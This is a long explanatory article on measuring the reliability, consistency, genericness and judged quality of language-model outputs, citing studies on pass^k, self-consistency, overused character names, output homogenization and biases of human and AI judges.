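$$R_{\text{prompt}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{reworded}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{original}}},\ 1\right)$$

Most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench when tasks were reworded, perhaps because the agent can take only a limited set of actions there. Several lost a lot on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question may start a different web search, and the error carries through the later steps. Surprisingly, casual phrasing could reduce accuracy even though most models handled failed tools and changed data formats well.

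Some of the rewordings may have changed the task, though. One sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewording asks for the population of Paris, which saves the agent a step. The ratio also has the same weakness as outcome consistency, because an agent that solves 10% of the tasks under either wording scores a perfect 1.

The study has other limits, most of which Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. It covers two benchmarks, with one set of tools and instructions for each. They set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, which removes most of the randomness in word choice, so the same agents may be less reliable at ordinary settings. Stronger models have come out since.

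A more basic objection is that reliability needs no measure of its own, because a sufficiently capable agent would also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for an agent that is right every time, but point out that current agents are far from that on realistic tasks. Even if two agents have the same accuracy, one may always fail on the same tasks, which its owner can find and send to a person, while the other fails on different tasks each time. Consistency is therefore worth measuring alongside accuracy, but it can't replace accuracy, since the owner of the first agent still has to find out which tasks it gets wrong.

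### Variation between runs, wordings and tasks

The difference between those two agents is a matter of where the variation lies. For scores from several tasks, each with several wordings and several runs per wording, the total variance splits into three parts:

$$\text{Var}(s) = \underbrace{\text{Var}_t(m_t)}_{\text{tasks}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_t\left[\text{Var}_w(m_{tw})\right]}_{\text{wordings}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{tw}\left[\text{Var}_r(s_{twr})\right]}_{\text{runs}}$$

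The score on run $r$ of wording $w$ of task $t$ is $s_{twr}$, the average score for one wording is $m_{tw}$, and the average for the whole task is $m_t$. Repeating one prompt measures only how much scores vary around that wording's average, $s_{twr} - m_{tw}$, and misses how far that average is from the task's average, $m_{tw} - m_t$.

Suppose two agents each succeed on 60% of attempts. The first always solves the same 60% of the tasks, and the second has a 60% chance on every task. Both agents' scores have a total variance of 0.24, but all of it lies between tasks for the first agent and between runs for the second. Their pass^10 is 60% and 0.6%, respectively.

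Real agents fall between these extremes. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran the GPT-5 agent three times on each task, it succeeded on 57.6% of attempts and solved 45.4% of the tasks all three times. Much of the variation in its results came from differences between tasks, because if every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved only about 19% of them all three times.

They also tried to remove the variation between runs by setting the temperature to zero and controlling other sources of randomness. Two smaller models became more reliable, but a third became less so, and its rate of three successes in three runs fell from 22.2% to 16.6%. All three models still solved some tasks in one run and failed them in another, so their three-in-three rates stayed below their average success rates. Small cosmetic changes to the screen also lowered the three-in-three rate for Claude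 Sonnet 4.6 from 61.2% to 55.7%.

Some of the apparent randomness between runs came from vague instructions. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote vague requests to state what counted as success, the share of tasks the GPT-5 agent completed in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. The agent may have followed different reasonable readings of the original requests on different runs. An ordinary user would probably gain less from writing clearer requests, because the researchers drew on the grading scripts to write theirs.

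An average over many tasks can also hide variation between runs. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models the same multiple-choice questions ten times. At a temperature of 0.7, Llama 3 8B, a small and now old model, got 52% of the questions right, with a standard deviation of only half a percentage point between repeats. Yet it chose the same answer at least nine times out of ten on only a quarter of the questions. The score stayed steady because the effects of its changed answers cancelled out over the whole test. A stable benchmark score is therefore no evidence that a user who asks one question twice will get the same answer.

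Differences between tasks also need care, because the tasks that matter most may have the lowest scores. In *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 2,069 open-ended clinical questions that specialist physicians had written and reviewed. The average score was 57.2%, and performance was 13.3% lower in high-risk scenarios. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the top-scoring model, so the ranking calls for more caution than the drop across all six models.

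### Measuring steadiness when answers have grades

Most professional work can't be graded well as pass or fail, because a usable but thin legal memo would count the same as an excellent one. Experts can instead write a list of weighted criteria and score each answer by how many it meets. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test on laboratory procedures, gives 0, 1 or 2 points per criterion and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. An AI judge does the marking, and the coarse scale is meant to make its marks more stable. If the judge marked the same answer differently each time, an evaluator could mistake that for variation in the answers.

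The average score leaves out too much to be the only result reported. The spread, a low percentile and a high percentile together describe the typical, bad and good answers a user would get. The table gives these figures for ten made-up answers from each of the three systems in the first section.

| System | Ten scores, in order | Mean | Standard deviation | 10th percentile | 90th percentile | Worst of 3 |
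|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55, 57, 58, 59, 60, 60, 61, 62, 63, 65 | 60 | 3 | 57 | 63 | 57 |
| B | 40, 48, 52, 56, 59, 61, 64, 68, 73, 79 | 60 | 12 | 47 | 74 | 49 |
| C | 80, 82, 83, 84, 85, 85, 86, 87, 88, 90 | 85 | 3 | 82 | 88 | 82 |

The last column is a worst-of-k score, the average of the lowest score in every possible group of k answers. It is the counterpart of pass^k for graded work. *Bridging the Knowledge-Action Gap by Evaluating LLMs in Dynamic Dental Clinical Scenarios* (2026) uses it to look for occasional bad answers, with ten runs on each of 74 dental cases. That evaluation draws groups of k answers at random and averages their lowest scores, but there is also an exact formula. With the $n$ scores for a task in order from the lowest, $s_{(1)}$, upwards, it is

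$$\text{worst-of-}k = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}}\sum_{i=1}^{n-k+1}\binom{n-i}{k-1}\,s_{(i)}$$

Ten answers form 120 possible groups of three, and the lowest score appears in 36 of them, so it carries 30% of the weight. System B scores 49 on this measure, well below its average of 60. A hospital might reasonably prefer A to B on this basis, because a patient may see only one answer and never know that a better one was possible.

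Worst-of-k can mislead someone looking for excellent work. A beats B on this measure because all of A's answers are ordinary, even though three of B's ten answers score higher than anything A produced. A and C differ only in how high they score, so the scale has to leave room above ordinary competence. If the criteria covered only basic requirements, A and C might both score close to 100, and no number of repeats would reveal the difference.

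Percentiles from ten answers are rough, since one unusual answer can shift them a lot. Results from related tasks are also weaker evidence than the same number of results from unrelated tasks. Several tasks in BenchBench-Protocol come from the same laboratory procedure, and a model that misunderstands the procedure may fail all of them. *BenchBench-Protocol* therefore calculates its margins of error by resampling whole procedures instead of single tasks. It also reports the expected best of k answers, which, like a high percentile, helps show whether a system has a quality ceiling.

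### Whether agreement is a sign of correctness

All these measures need someone to mark the answers, which takes a lot of work. Much of that work would be unnecessary if agreement between a model's own answers showed that they were right. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) sets out the usual reasoning that several routes may lead to the one correct answer, while wrong answers vary. Self-consistency, a widely used method based on this reasoning, involves asking a model the same question many times and taking the most common answer.

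The method often improves accuracy, but the amount of agreement is a weak guide to whether a particular answer is right. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that participants in a graduate computer science course had collected from three GPT-4.1 models by asking each question 50 times. The rank correlation between the level of agreement and whether the most common answer was correct ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

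GPT-4.1, the most consistent model, showed the weakest relation between agreement and correctness on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of its answers agreed, and in 48% of those cases the shared answer was wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed with itself less often but was right about as often. The participants hadn't recorded the exact model versions, so Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with fixed versions and found the same pattern. Both models are old, and current ones make far fewer mistakes on these questions, so the 48% doesn't reflect current error rates.

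Agreement between runs isn't evidence that an answer is right when the model tends to repeat the same mistake. Suppose a question has two plausible answers, and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. The majority of nine answers will then be right 73% of the time. If the model gives the right one only 40% of the time, the majority will be right just 27% of the time, and more runs will make the wrong answer look increasingly certain.

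Most tests contain questions of both kinds. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) cites earlier work in which majority-vote accuracy rose and then fell as the number of answers grew, because the questions were a mix of easy and hard. Suppose a model has an 85% chance of being right on half the questions and a 40% chance on the other half. Its overall accuracy is 62.5% with one answer, about 65% with a vote of three, 63% with nine and 59% with 21. By then the vote is right on nearly all the easy questions, but its accuracy on the hard ones keeps falling.

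Reasoning before answering seems to make mistakes coincide more. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this with two Qwen3 models whose step-by-step reasoning can be switched on or off without any other change to the model. For each problem, he calculated the chance that two of a model's wrong answers were the same:

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

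In this formula, $n$ is the number of wrong answers and $n_a$ is how many of them were $a$. If a model gives six wrong answers, four of them "12" and the other two different from each other, $C$ is 12/30, or 0.4.

With reasoning on, $C$ rose in all ten comparisons (both models on five problem sets). For the larger model on one mathematics set, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49. The models also made fewer mistakes with reasoning on, so Althoubi repeated the analysis on problems with at least two wrong answers in both modes. $C$ still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough of these problems.

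Reasoning still made the models right more often, and the share of problems they got mostly wrong shrank by a factor of about 2.7. On the main mathematics set, voting closed about a quarter of the remaining gap to perfect accuracy with or without reasoning. But agreement between runs is less informative with reasoning, because when a reasoning model is wrong, a second run is more likely to repeat the mistake.

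Agreement between runs is stronger evidence that an answer is right when the runs use a higher temperature, which makes a model's answers vary more. In the study by Pinhanez and colleagues, Llama 3 8B gave consistent answers to 53% of the questions at a temperature of 0.3, and 81% of those answers were right. At a temperature of 1.0, it was consistent on only 11% of the questions, but 94% of those answers were right. Raising the temperature helped much less with a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. At 0.3, it was consistent on 98% of the questions and consistently wrong on 18%. At 1.0, it was still consistently wrong on 16%. According to the account in the previous section, post-training can make a model give the same answer nearly every time, whether or not that answer is right.

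Asking a model to check its own work has a similar problem, because the check may rest on the same misunderstanding as the answer. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* measured how consistently ten leading models applied a concept between writing an answer and later grading it. The more consistent models tended to be more vulnerable to a set of medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. Ten models are too few to show that consistency causes this vulnerability, but the result does not support treating an answer as safe because the model that wrote it approved it.

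It is hard even to tell whether two free-text answers agree. Wu and colleagues found that automatic measures matched people's judgments of similarity less well on real users' prompts than on questions from a standard data set. An evaluator using such a measure may count two memos with opposite advice as consistent because they share most of their wording.

Consulting several different models helps only if they make different mistakes. Ding compared the GPT answers with answers from Claude models and found that the smaller models of the two families chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) gives a stronger example from a test of 34 models on clinical questions. On each of the 15 worst questions, more than half of the models made a high-risk error, and many of them chose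 the same wrong answer. Giving the models clean evidence with each question cut the average rate of high-risk errors over the whole test from 12.0% to 2.6%, a reduction that polling more models could not have achieved.

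## Measuring how generic a text is

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so researchers often measure properties of a text that a program can compute without judging the text's quality. Several of these properties reflect how generic the text is, meaning how much other writing resembles it. The other writing may be ordinary human prose or the same system's other answers, and a text can be generic in one sense but not the other.

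### Comparing one text with other writing

The most direct measure of typicality is the probability that a base model gives to a text. The program runs the text through the model and records the probability $p_i$ of each token that actually comes next. Researchers usually report the result as perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right)$$

Text with low perplexity is typical. If a model gives three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely options.

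Perplexity can be misleading for repetitive or famous text. The tenth copy of a sentence is very easy to predict, and the opening of *Pride and Prejudice* probably has a low perplexity under any large model because the training text contains it many times. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared perplexity scores with ratings that 25 people gave to each of 750 answers to open-ended requests. The scores followed the ratings less closely among answers of similar quality, where an evaluator would most want help.

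Counting shared phrases is cruder but easier to interpret. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared passages with a large collection of text from before 2023. For each word in a passage, they found the longest run of words starting there that also occurs in the collection, then averaged the lengths of these runs to get the passage's overlap. The measure misses paraphrased clichés, and its score rises when a passage contains a quotation or a legal formula.

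Anand and colleagues gave base models and their post-trained versions the same human-written openings from abstracts, fiction, opinion pieces, essays and news, and kept continuations of similar length. In all five genres, the human originals overlapped most with the collection, the base models' continuations less, and the post-trained models' continuations least. The overlap for human text may be inflated because the collection shares sources with some of the originals, but that doesn't affect the comparison between base and post-trained models.

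This can still be consistent with the idea that post-training favours typical text, if post-training makes a model's answers more like each other while moving their wording away from older human prose. AI detectors, which are classifiers for telling AI text from human text, recognise the resulting style easily. Pangram, one of the best, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained continuations and only 9.2% of the base models'.

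Much of that style seems to have a simple internal source. A model's state at each token is a long list of numbers, and Anand and colleagues averaged the difference between the states of the post-trained and base versions of each model. When they removed this component as the model wrote, Pangram's detection rate fell by 73 to 98 percentage points in eight of eleven models, but by less than six in two others. The altered text apparently stayed relevant and coherent. A recognisable AI style is therefore weak evidence about the content, at least in those eight models.

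### Overused names

Another approach divides a word's frequency in AI text by its frequency in human text. The human text has to be of the same kind. For example, "wizard" would look overused if AI fantasy stories were compared with newspaper articles.

Character names are convenient for measuring how generic a text is, because each one is a separate choice that a program can count. In an early example, Hamilton's *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) examined 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the most heavily post-trained of the three, kept reusing names such as Amara, whatever kind of author the prompt described.

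For *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages, most of them built around five given pictograms. They measured the "Slop Ratio", the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories share a name. Althoubi applied the same calculation to wrong answers. The ratio averaged 7.3% when the models chose names freely, and a model's most common name typically belonged to more than a fifth of its characters. Ordinary popularity doesn't explain this. Leo was the top name in both the French stories and the French birth records, but it accounted for 16.6% of the characters and only 0.7% of the births.

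A list of suspicious names is easy to get around. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues banned each model from using the 20 names it used most, those names almost disappeared, but some of the repetition moved to new ones, with one model naming 44 characters Hemlock. Overall repetition still fell by about three-quarters, but the share of English characters with a name found in US records dropped from 52% to 20%.

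A more elaborate method, which drafted several sets of names and rejected overused ones, cut the Slop Ratio by 95%. Three readers then compared the resulting stories with ordinary ones without knowing which was which. Where a majority had a preference, they found the new names more natural in six of eight pairs, but the ordinary stories more creative in seven of ten. Both results could be due to chance, and one reader was the study's first author. The results don't suggest that removing overused names, a well-known mark of AI fiction, improved the stories.

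### Comparing several answers to one request

To measure how much a system repeats itself, an evaluator collects several answers to the same request. The simplest measure is the share of two-word phrases across all the answers that are distinct. This share can be high even when the answers express the same idea in different words, and it tends to fall as texts get longer because longer texts repeat more phrases. In the names study, the share hardly changed between methods, even though the names changed a great deal.

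Embeddings are meant to capture meaning instead of wording. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual comparison between the lists $a$ and $b$ of two answers is their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

An evaluator can measure how alike two answers are by turning each into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculating the cosine similarity of the two lists. The similarity is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have little in common. The evaluator then averages it over all pairs of answers. A shared subject, format or tone raises the average even when the ideas differ.

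Counting ideas deals with that problem more directly. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, treat two answers as different only if someone who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so the same story with new character names counts once. They trained a classifier on 1,000 pairs they had labelled themselves, and it agreed with human labels on roughly three-quarters of 100 further pairs. The classifier's mistakes affect the count, as does any uncertainty about where one idea ends and the next begins.

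A plain count treats an idea that came up once like one that came up nine times. The effective number of ideas allows for this. If $q_g$ is the share of answers in group $g$, it is

$$\exp\left(-\sum_g q_g \log q_g\right)$$

Suppose someone asks two systems, ten times each, how to thank a neighbour who fed the cat for a week. The first system suggests a bottle of wine seven times and home-made biscuits three times. The second suggests wine twice, biscuits twice, and six other things once each: dinner, a book token, a letter, a framed photograph of the cat, watering the neighbour's plants, and repainting her front door while she is at work. The last row of the table uses an assumed cosine similarity of 0.9 between answers with the same idea and 0.7 between answers with different ideas.

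| Measure | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct ideas | 2 | 8 |
| Effective number of ideas | 1.8 | 7.6 |
| Chance that two answers share an idea | 53% | 4% |
| Average cosine similarity | 0.81 | 0.71 |

The number of ideas differs by a factor of four but the average similarity differs by only 0.1, so an evaluator who saw only the last row might think the two systems were much alike. None of the four measures shows that repainting the door is a very bad idea.

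*NoveltyBench* therefore combines the count with a quality score. It imagines a user who reads the answers in order and, after each one, asks for another with probability $p$. The utility $U$ of $k$ answers is then a weighted average in which later answers count for less:

$$U = \frac{n_1u_1 + p\,n_2u_2 + \dots + p^{k-1}n_ku_k}{1 + p + \dots + p^{k-1}}$$

Here $n_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ contains a new idea and 0 if it repeats an earlier one, and $u_i$ is its quality from 1 to 10, estimated by a reward model. The paper sets $p$ to 0.8. If every answer has a quality of 7 (higher than the front door deserves), the first system scores about 2.4 when the biscuits first appear in the fourth answer, and the second scores about 6.1 when its two repeats come fifth and ninth.

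Zhang, Diddee and colleagues ran 20 models ten times on each of 1,100 prompts. GPT-4o averaged 2.9 distinct answers out of ten, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.8. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, averaged the most at 6.7, but many of its distinct answers were not much use, and its utility score of 2.8 was below GPT-4o's 3.3. All these models are old now, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The quality scores also come from a reward model, which may favor typical answers, as raters seem to.

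### Do different models give the same answers?

*Artificial Hivemind* suggests that switching models to get different suggestions helps less than one would hope. Jiang and colleagues collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users, and reported results for 25 models in detail. The average similarity between a single model's answers to a request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

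Whether a similarity of 0.8 is high depends on the comparison. Jiang and colleagues reported a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers, but most of those pairs are about unrelated subjects. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) uses many of the same answers but makes a fairer comparison, between answers that respond to the same request with different ideas. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Same-request pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so answering the same question explains much of the measured similarity, but not all of it. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the random pairs only as a reference for the scale.

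The two groups also disagree about the study's best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers in two dimensions and saw two clusters, one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver. The plot was misleading, because when Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label 2,150 of the original study's answers by what they compared time to, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving. In a newer set of 15 models, 80.5% of answers used a river. The answers are concentrated on one idea, with a long tail of rare ones.

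Neither study shows whether people would write less generic answers. The river has been a standard metaphor for time since antiquity, and many human writers might well choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdsourced human answers and dropped it because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett compared models' answers with people's on standard creativity tasks, such as listing uses for a fork. The models' answers resembled each other far more than people's did, according to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI "Creativity" is More Predictable Than Human Thought*. Neuroscience News also reports that individual model answers were typically rated about as creative as the average person's, or more so. The preprint, *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), reports that the difference in similarity remained after controlling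 for the structure of the answers, but notes that the study used only one measure of originality, which was based on similarity. Current models, taken together, seem to offer a narrower range of answers than people do, and this comparison is better evidence of that than any similarity threshold.

### Revisions that all move the same way

AI can also make human writing more alike. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 student essays on self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised a first draft after comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and compared the essays' embeddings before and after revision.

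The students' revisions were small and went in many directions, while the models' were larger and nearly all went in one direction, towards a region where no human essay lay. This happened even when the models were told to correct only the grammar. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku's grammar edit changed this to a claim that America was not ready until it could introduce them efficiently enough to reap their advantages.

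Embeddings capture both style and meaning, so the common direction could be partly a shift to more formal prose. Word counts support this, since the models used 40% to 60% fewer pronouns and 57% to 90% more adjectives in general revisions. Abdulhai and colleagues also measured how far word frequencies moved from the first draft, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two texts use the same words equally often. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3, while those by Claude Haiku, which changed the meaning least, averaged 0.48. This measure counts replacing a word with a synonym as a change, so it overstates changes of substance.

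In a separate experiment, 100 writers wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. People who let a model write much of their essay took a neutral position 68.9% more often than people who had no access to one. But the writers decided how much to use the model, and those without a firm opinion may have relied on it more. An AI judge also classified the essays. The edited student essays are stronger evidence that AI revision makes texts more alike, though nobody asked experts whether the edited versions were worse.

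### What experts mean by slop

Many readers have a blunter word for generic AI text. In the names study, "slop" means wording that is far more frequent in AI text than in human text, a definition that needs no verdict on merit. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, tried instead to capture the complaint about quality. They asked 19 experts in fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy to define the term, and sorted the replies into three themes:

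- The usefulness of the information, which covers how much the text says for its length and whether it is relevant.
- The quality of the information, which covers factual errors and bias.
- The quality of the style, which covers repetitive or formulaic structure, coherence and tone.

Three professional copy-editors then marked problems in news articles and short answers to search questions, some of them written by people, and judged whether each text was slop overall. They often highlighted the same passages but barely agreed on the overall verdict. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.12 to 0.11 between pairs of editors. Kappa tends to be low when one label is rare, but a measure that corrects for this reached only 0.21. Texts with more marked problems were more likely to be labelled slop, so the verdicts weren't arbitrary. The editors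 probably differed over how many problems a text could have before they called it slop.

Models did badly at the same task. The editors called about 35% of the texts slop, while GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini flagged between 3% and 8%. GPT-5 caught 12% of the texts that the editors had labelled as slop, and the other two caught 8%. The labels explain part of this failure, since no model could closely match the verdicts of editors who disagreed with each other. But the models' low rates also suggest that they passed writing that professionals found poor. All three models are old, and newer ones may do better. Shaib and colleagues had no more success with automatic text statistics. The best set, based on sentence structure, scored 0.68 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect separation gets 1.

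Several of the experts' complaints, such as factual errors and irrelevance, are unrelated to how generic a text is. A false claim can be original. The experts also marked slop in some of the human-written articles.

### When a generic answer is a mediocre one

For some tasks, a high genericness score is not evidence against an answer, and pushing for variety can do harm. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is excellent, even though it appears in many textbooks. Every pharmacist should give the same answer about the maximum dose of a painkiller. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) asked models for five responses to questions with one correct answer. When they used general instructions to be diverse, or a high temperature, they got two different answers on average, at least one of which had to be wrong.

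Jain and colleagues sort requests into eight types by what can usefully vary. The table uses five of these types and adds a last column on what repetition suggests about quality.

| Request | What can usefully vary | What repeated answers suggest |
|---|---|---|
| A fact with one correct answer | Nothing | Nothing, until someone checks the answer |
| A mathematics problem | The method | Little, unless the usual method fails |
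| Why is Isaac Newton famous? | The facts and perspectives chosen | Possibly a gap in coverage |
| A good present for Mother's Day | The suggestions | A poor service to people with unusual needs |
| A riddle or a story | Plot, form, tone and setting | A real weakness, if the user wants something new |

The choice of measure also matters. Jain and colleagues had 22 people judge whether the answers in 105 pairs were meaningfully different. Embedding distance correlated with their judgments at about 0.8, and differences in vocabulary at about 0.65. A measure based on how well a file-compression program could shrink the answers reached only 0.28. AI judges that were told what should vary for each type of request reached 0.90 or more. Embedding distance did worst on questions with one correct answer, where it picks up wording changes that no user would care about.

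Being generic lowers an answer's quality most directly when its value depends on other people not having it. A slogan is worth less to a company if three competitors received the same one, however well it reads. But it hardly matters if a private thank-you letter resembles thousands that other people have sent.

Repetition also limits what a user can gain by asking again. If ten answers contain only two ideas, both ordinary, more attempts under the same conditions are unlikely to produce an outstanding result. The lack of variety does the user no harm if one of the two ideas is outstanding.

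In most professional work, the faults that matter hardly affect these measures. The tax advice failed to mention Anna's August 2027 deadline, which an expert would have looked for. Adding a sentence about it would barely have changed the text's perplexity, embedding or choice of words.

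## How readers and AI judges mistake polish for quality

To catch faults like the omission in Anna's tax advice, evaluators need ordinary readers, experts or AI judges, which are language models that score or compare answers. All three can mistake a polished answer for a good one, though experts seem to do so least often.

### Trained writers and lay readers

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, showed the same passages to trained writers and lay readers. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all students or graduates of leading US creative writing programmes, to compete with three models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors, including Virginia Woolf and Sally Rooney. Writers and models worked from the same brief, which contained 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of the new passage's intended content. Each passage was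 200 to 450 words long.

The 28 writers then served as the expert judges, but none judged their own work. They saw pairs of passages with the same content, one by a person and one by a model, and chose the better written one without knowing which was which. A group of 131 college-educated lay readers did the same. Three experts and five lay readers voted on each pair.

In the first round, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all old models now, had only the brief. For the second, Chakrabarty and Dhillon bought the books of 30 living authors on the list and fine-tuned GPT-4o on each author's works, leaving out the passage it had to imitate. The table shows how often the majority preferred the AI passage.

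| Judges | Models with the brief only | GPT-4o fine-tuned on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 17.3% | 62.2% |
| Lay readers | 56.0% | 68.9% |

The experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs in the first round but mostly preferred the AI passage in the second. The lay readers leaned towards the AI passage in both rounds, but 56% of 150 pairs is close enough to half that chance could explain it.

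A companion study with 516 general readers and the same 28 experts makes chance an unlikely explanation. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports an odds ratio of 1.82 among general readers in favour of the prompted models' writing. These readers chose the AI passage about 57% of the time, which is less than the ratio suggests, because it divides the odds of choosing an AI passage by the odds of choosing a human one and so squares the ordinary odds. By the same arithmetic, a single expert chose the human passage a little under three-quarters of the time, so the majority votes make the experts look more united than they were.

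The experts still agreed with each other far more than the lay readers did. On writing quality, the experts' kappa was 0.41 in the first round and 0.67 in the second, while the lay readers' kappa in the companion study was about 0.1 in both rounds. The 57% lay preference therefore averages very different tastes and is weak evidence of what any one reader would choose.

### What each group looked for

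Every judge had to explain each choice in a few sentences. Lay readers mostly praised writing that flowed, was well organised or was easy to follow, and described its emotional effect in general words such as "moving" or "powerful". One complained that the sentences were unbearably long in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for writing long sentences.

Experts wrote more, quoted more, and discussed the narrator's perspective, the imagery and the rhythm of sentences. Two experts judging the same imitation of Annie Ernaux objected to a passage that kept spelling out the narrator's discomfort among wealthy people. Both preferred the version in which the narrator watches a girl eat and remarks, "I didn't know what yogurt was."

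The lay readers' reasons largely described fluency, so asking such readers which answer is better may mainly show which is easier to read. Experts can make the same mistake. One writer, after learning that they had chosen AI passages, admitted looking mainly for readability and worried that they had passed over something newer.

Readers can also miss factual errors in fluent text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an old ChatGPT answer that falsely claimed an SD card doesn't need a power supply. Two of three crowd workers rated the answer entirely accurate, and the third rated it mostly accurate. All five AI judges in that comparison rated it only partially accurate, so AI judges can catch general-knowledge errors that human readers miss.

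### Sharper eyes or a shared taste?

The two groups may differ because experts notice defects that other readers overlook. The comments on the Ernaux imitation support this, since both experts independently pointed to the same fault. The experts also changed sides in the second round, which suggests that they weren't simply loyal to human writing. Pangram, the AI detector from the previous section, flagged 97% of the first-round AI passages but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned model. In the first round, experts were much less likely to choose a passage that Pangram flagged with confidence, while general readers showed no such aversion.

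The other explanation is that the experts share the taste of one school. They came from similar programmes, and one of them said that students arrive having read the same books. Another compared the sameness of AI writing to the sameness these programmes produce. The fine-tuned model imitated authors these programmes admire, so the experts may have preferred its writing because it matched their taste. Their high agreement doesn't show which explanation is right, because people with the same training would agree either way. Stylistic features such as clichés accounted for only about 16% of the experts' aversion to detectable AI text, so dislike of a familiar style could explain much of the rest.

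Both explanations are probably partly right about fiction, and using judges from other literary traditions would help to tell them apart. The second explanation is much weaker for professional work, where many defects can be checked. For example, Anna's tax advice left out the August 2027 deadline, and readers can check that against US tax rules whatever they think of the prose.

The study's design also limits what it can show about fiction. A 450-word passage is too short to show whether a plot holds together, and a good imitation need not be good original writing. The human competitors were early-career writers who may have had little practice at imitation. The experts all lived in the United States and were judging work by their peers. The two rounds differ in more than the training, since the second covers only 30 of the 50 authors and one of the three models.

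### Lists, flattery and vague answers

AI judges are much cheaper than experts, and developers use similar models to supply rewards in training. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four reward models and three AI judges favoured five superficial features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, a model rewrote answers to 100 questions to exaggerate that feature. For example, a plain statement that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure became one about "hemodynamic homeostasis".

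Because rewriting can change an answer in other ways too, Bharadwaj and colleagues had the model rewrite the exaggerated answer back into a plain one and compared the two rewritten versions. Three people also chose between the answers in each pair.

The models chose the answer with a list 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists too, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. The AI judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about half for people. Averaged over the five features, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs.

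These models are old, and the exaggerated answers are cruder than most real ones. But the result for vagueness is worrying for anyone trying to detect consistently average answers, because fluent but average answers tend to be vague in the same way, with many broad claims and few specific ones.

Some of these biases probably come from preference data, as the typicality bias may. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers had a list, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on extra pairs that marked the exaggerated answer as worse, but the models' average disagreement with people fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

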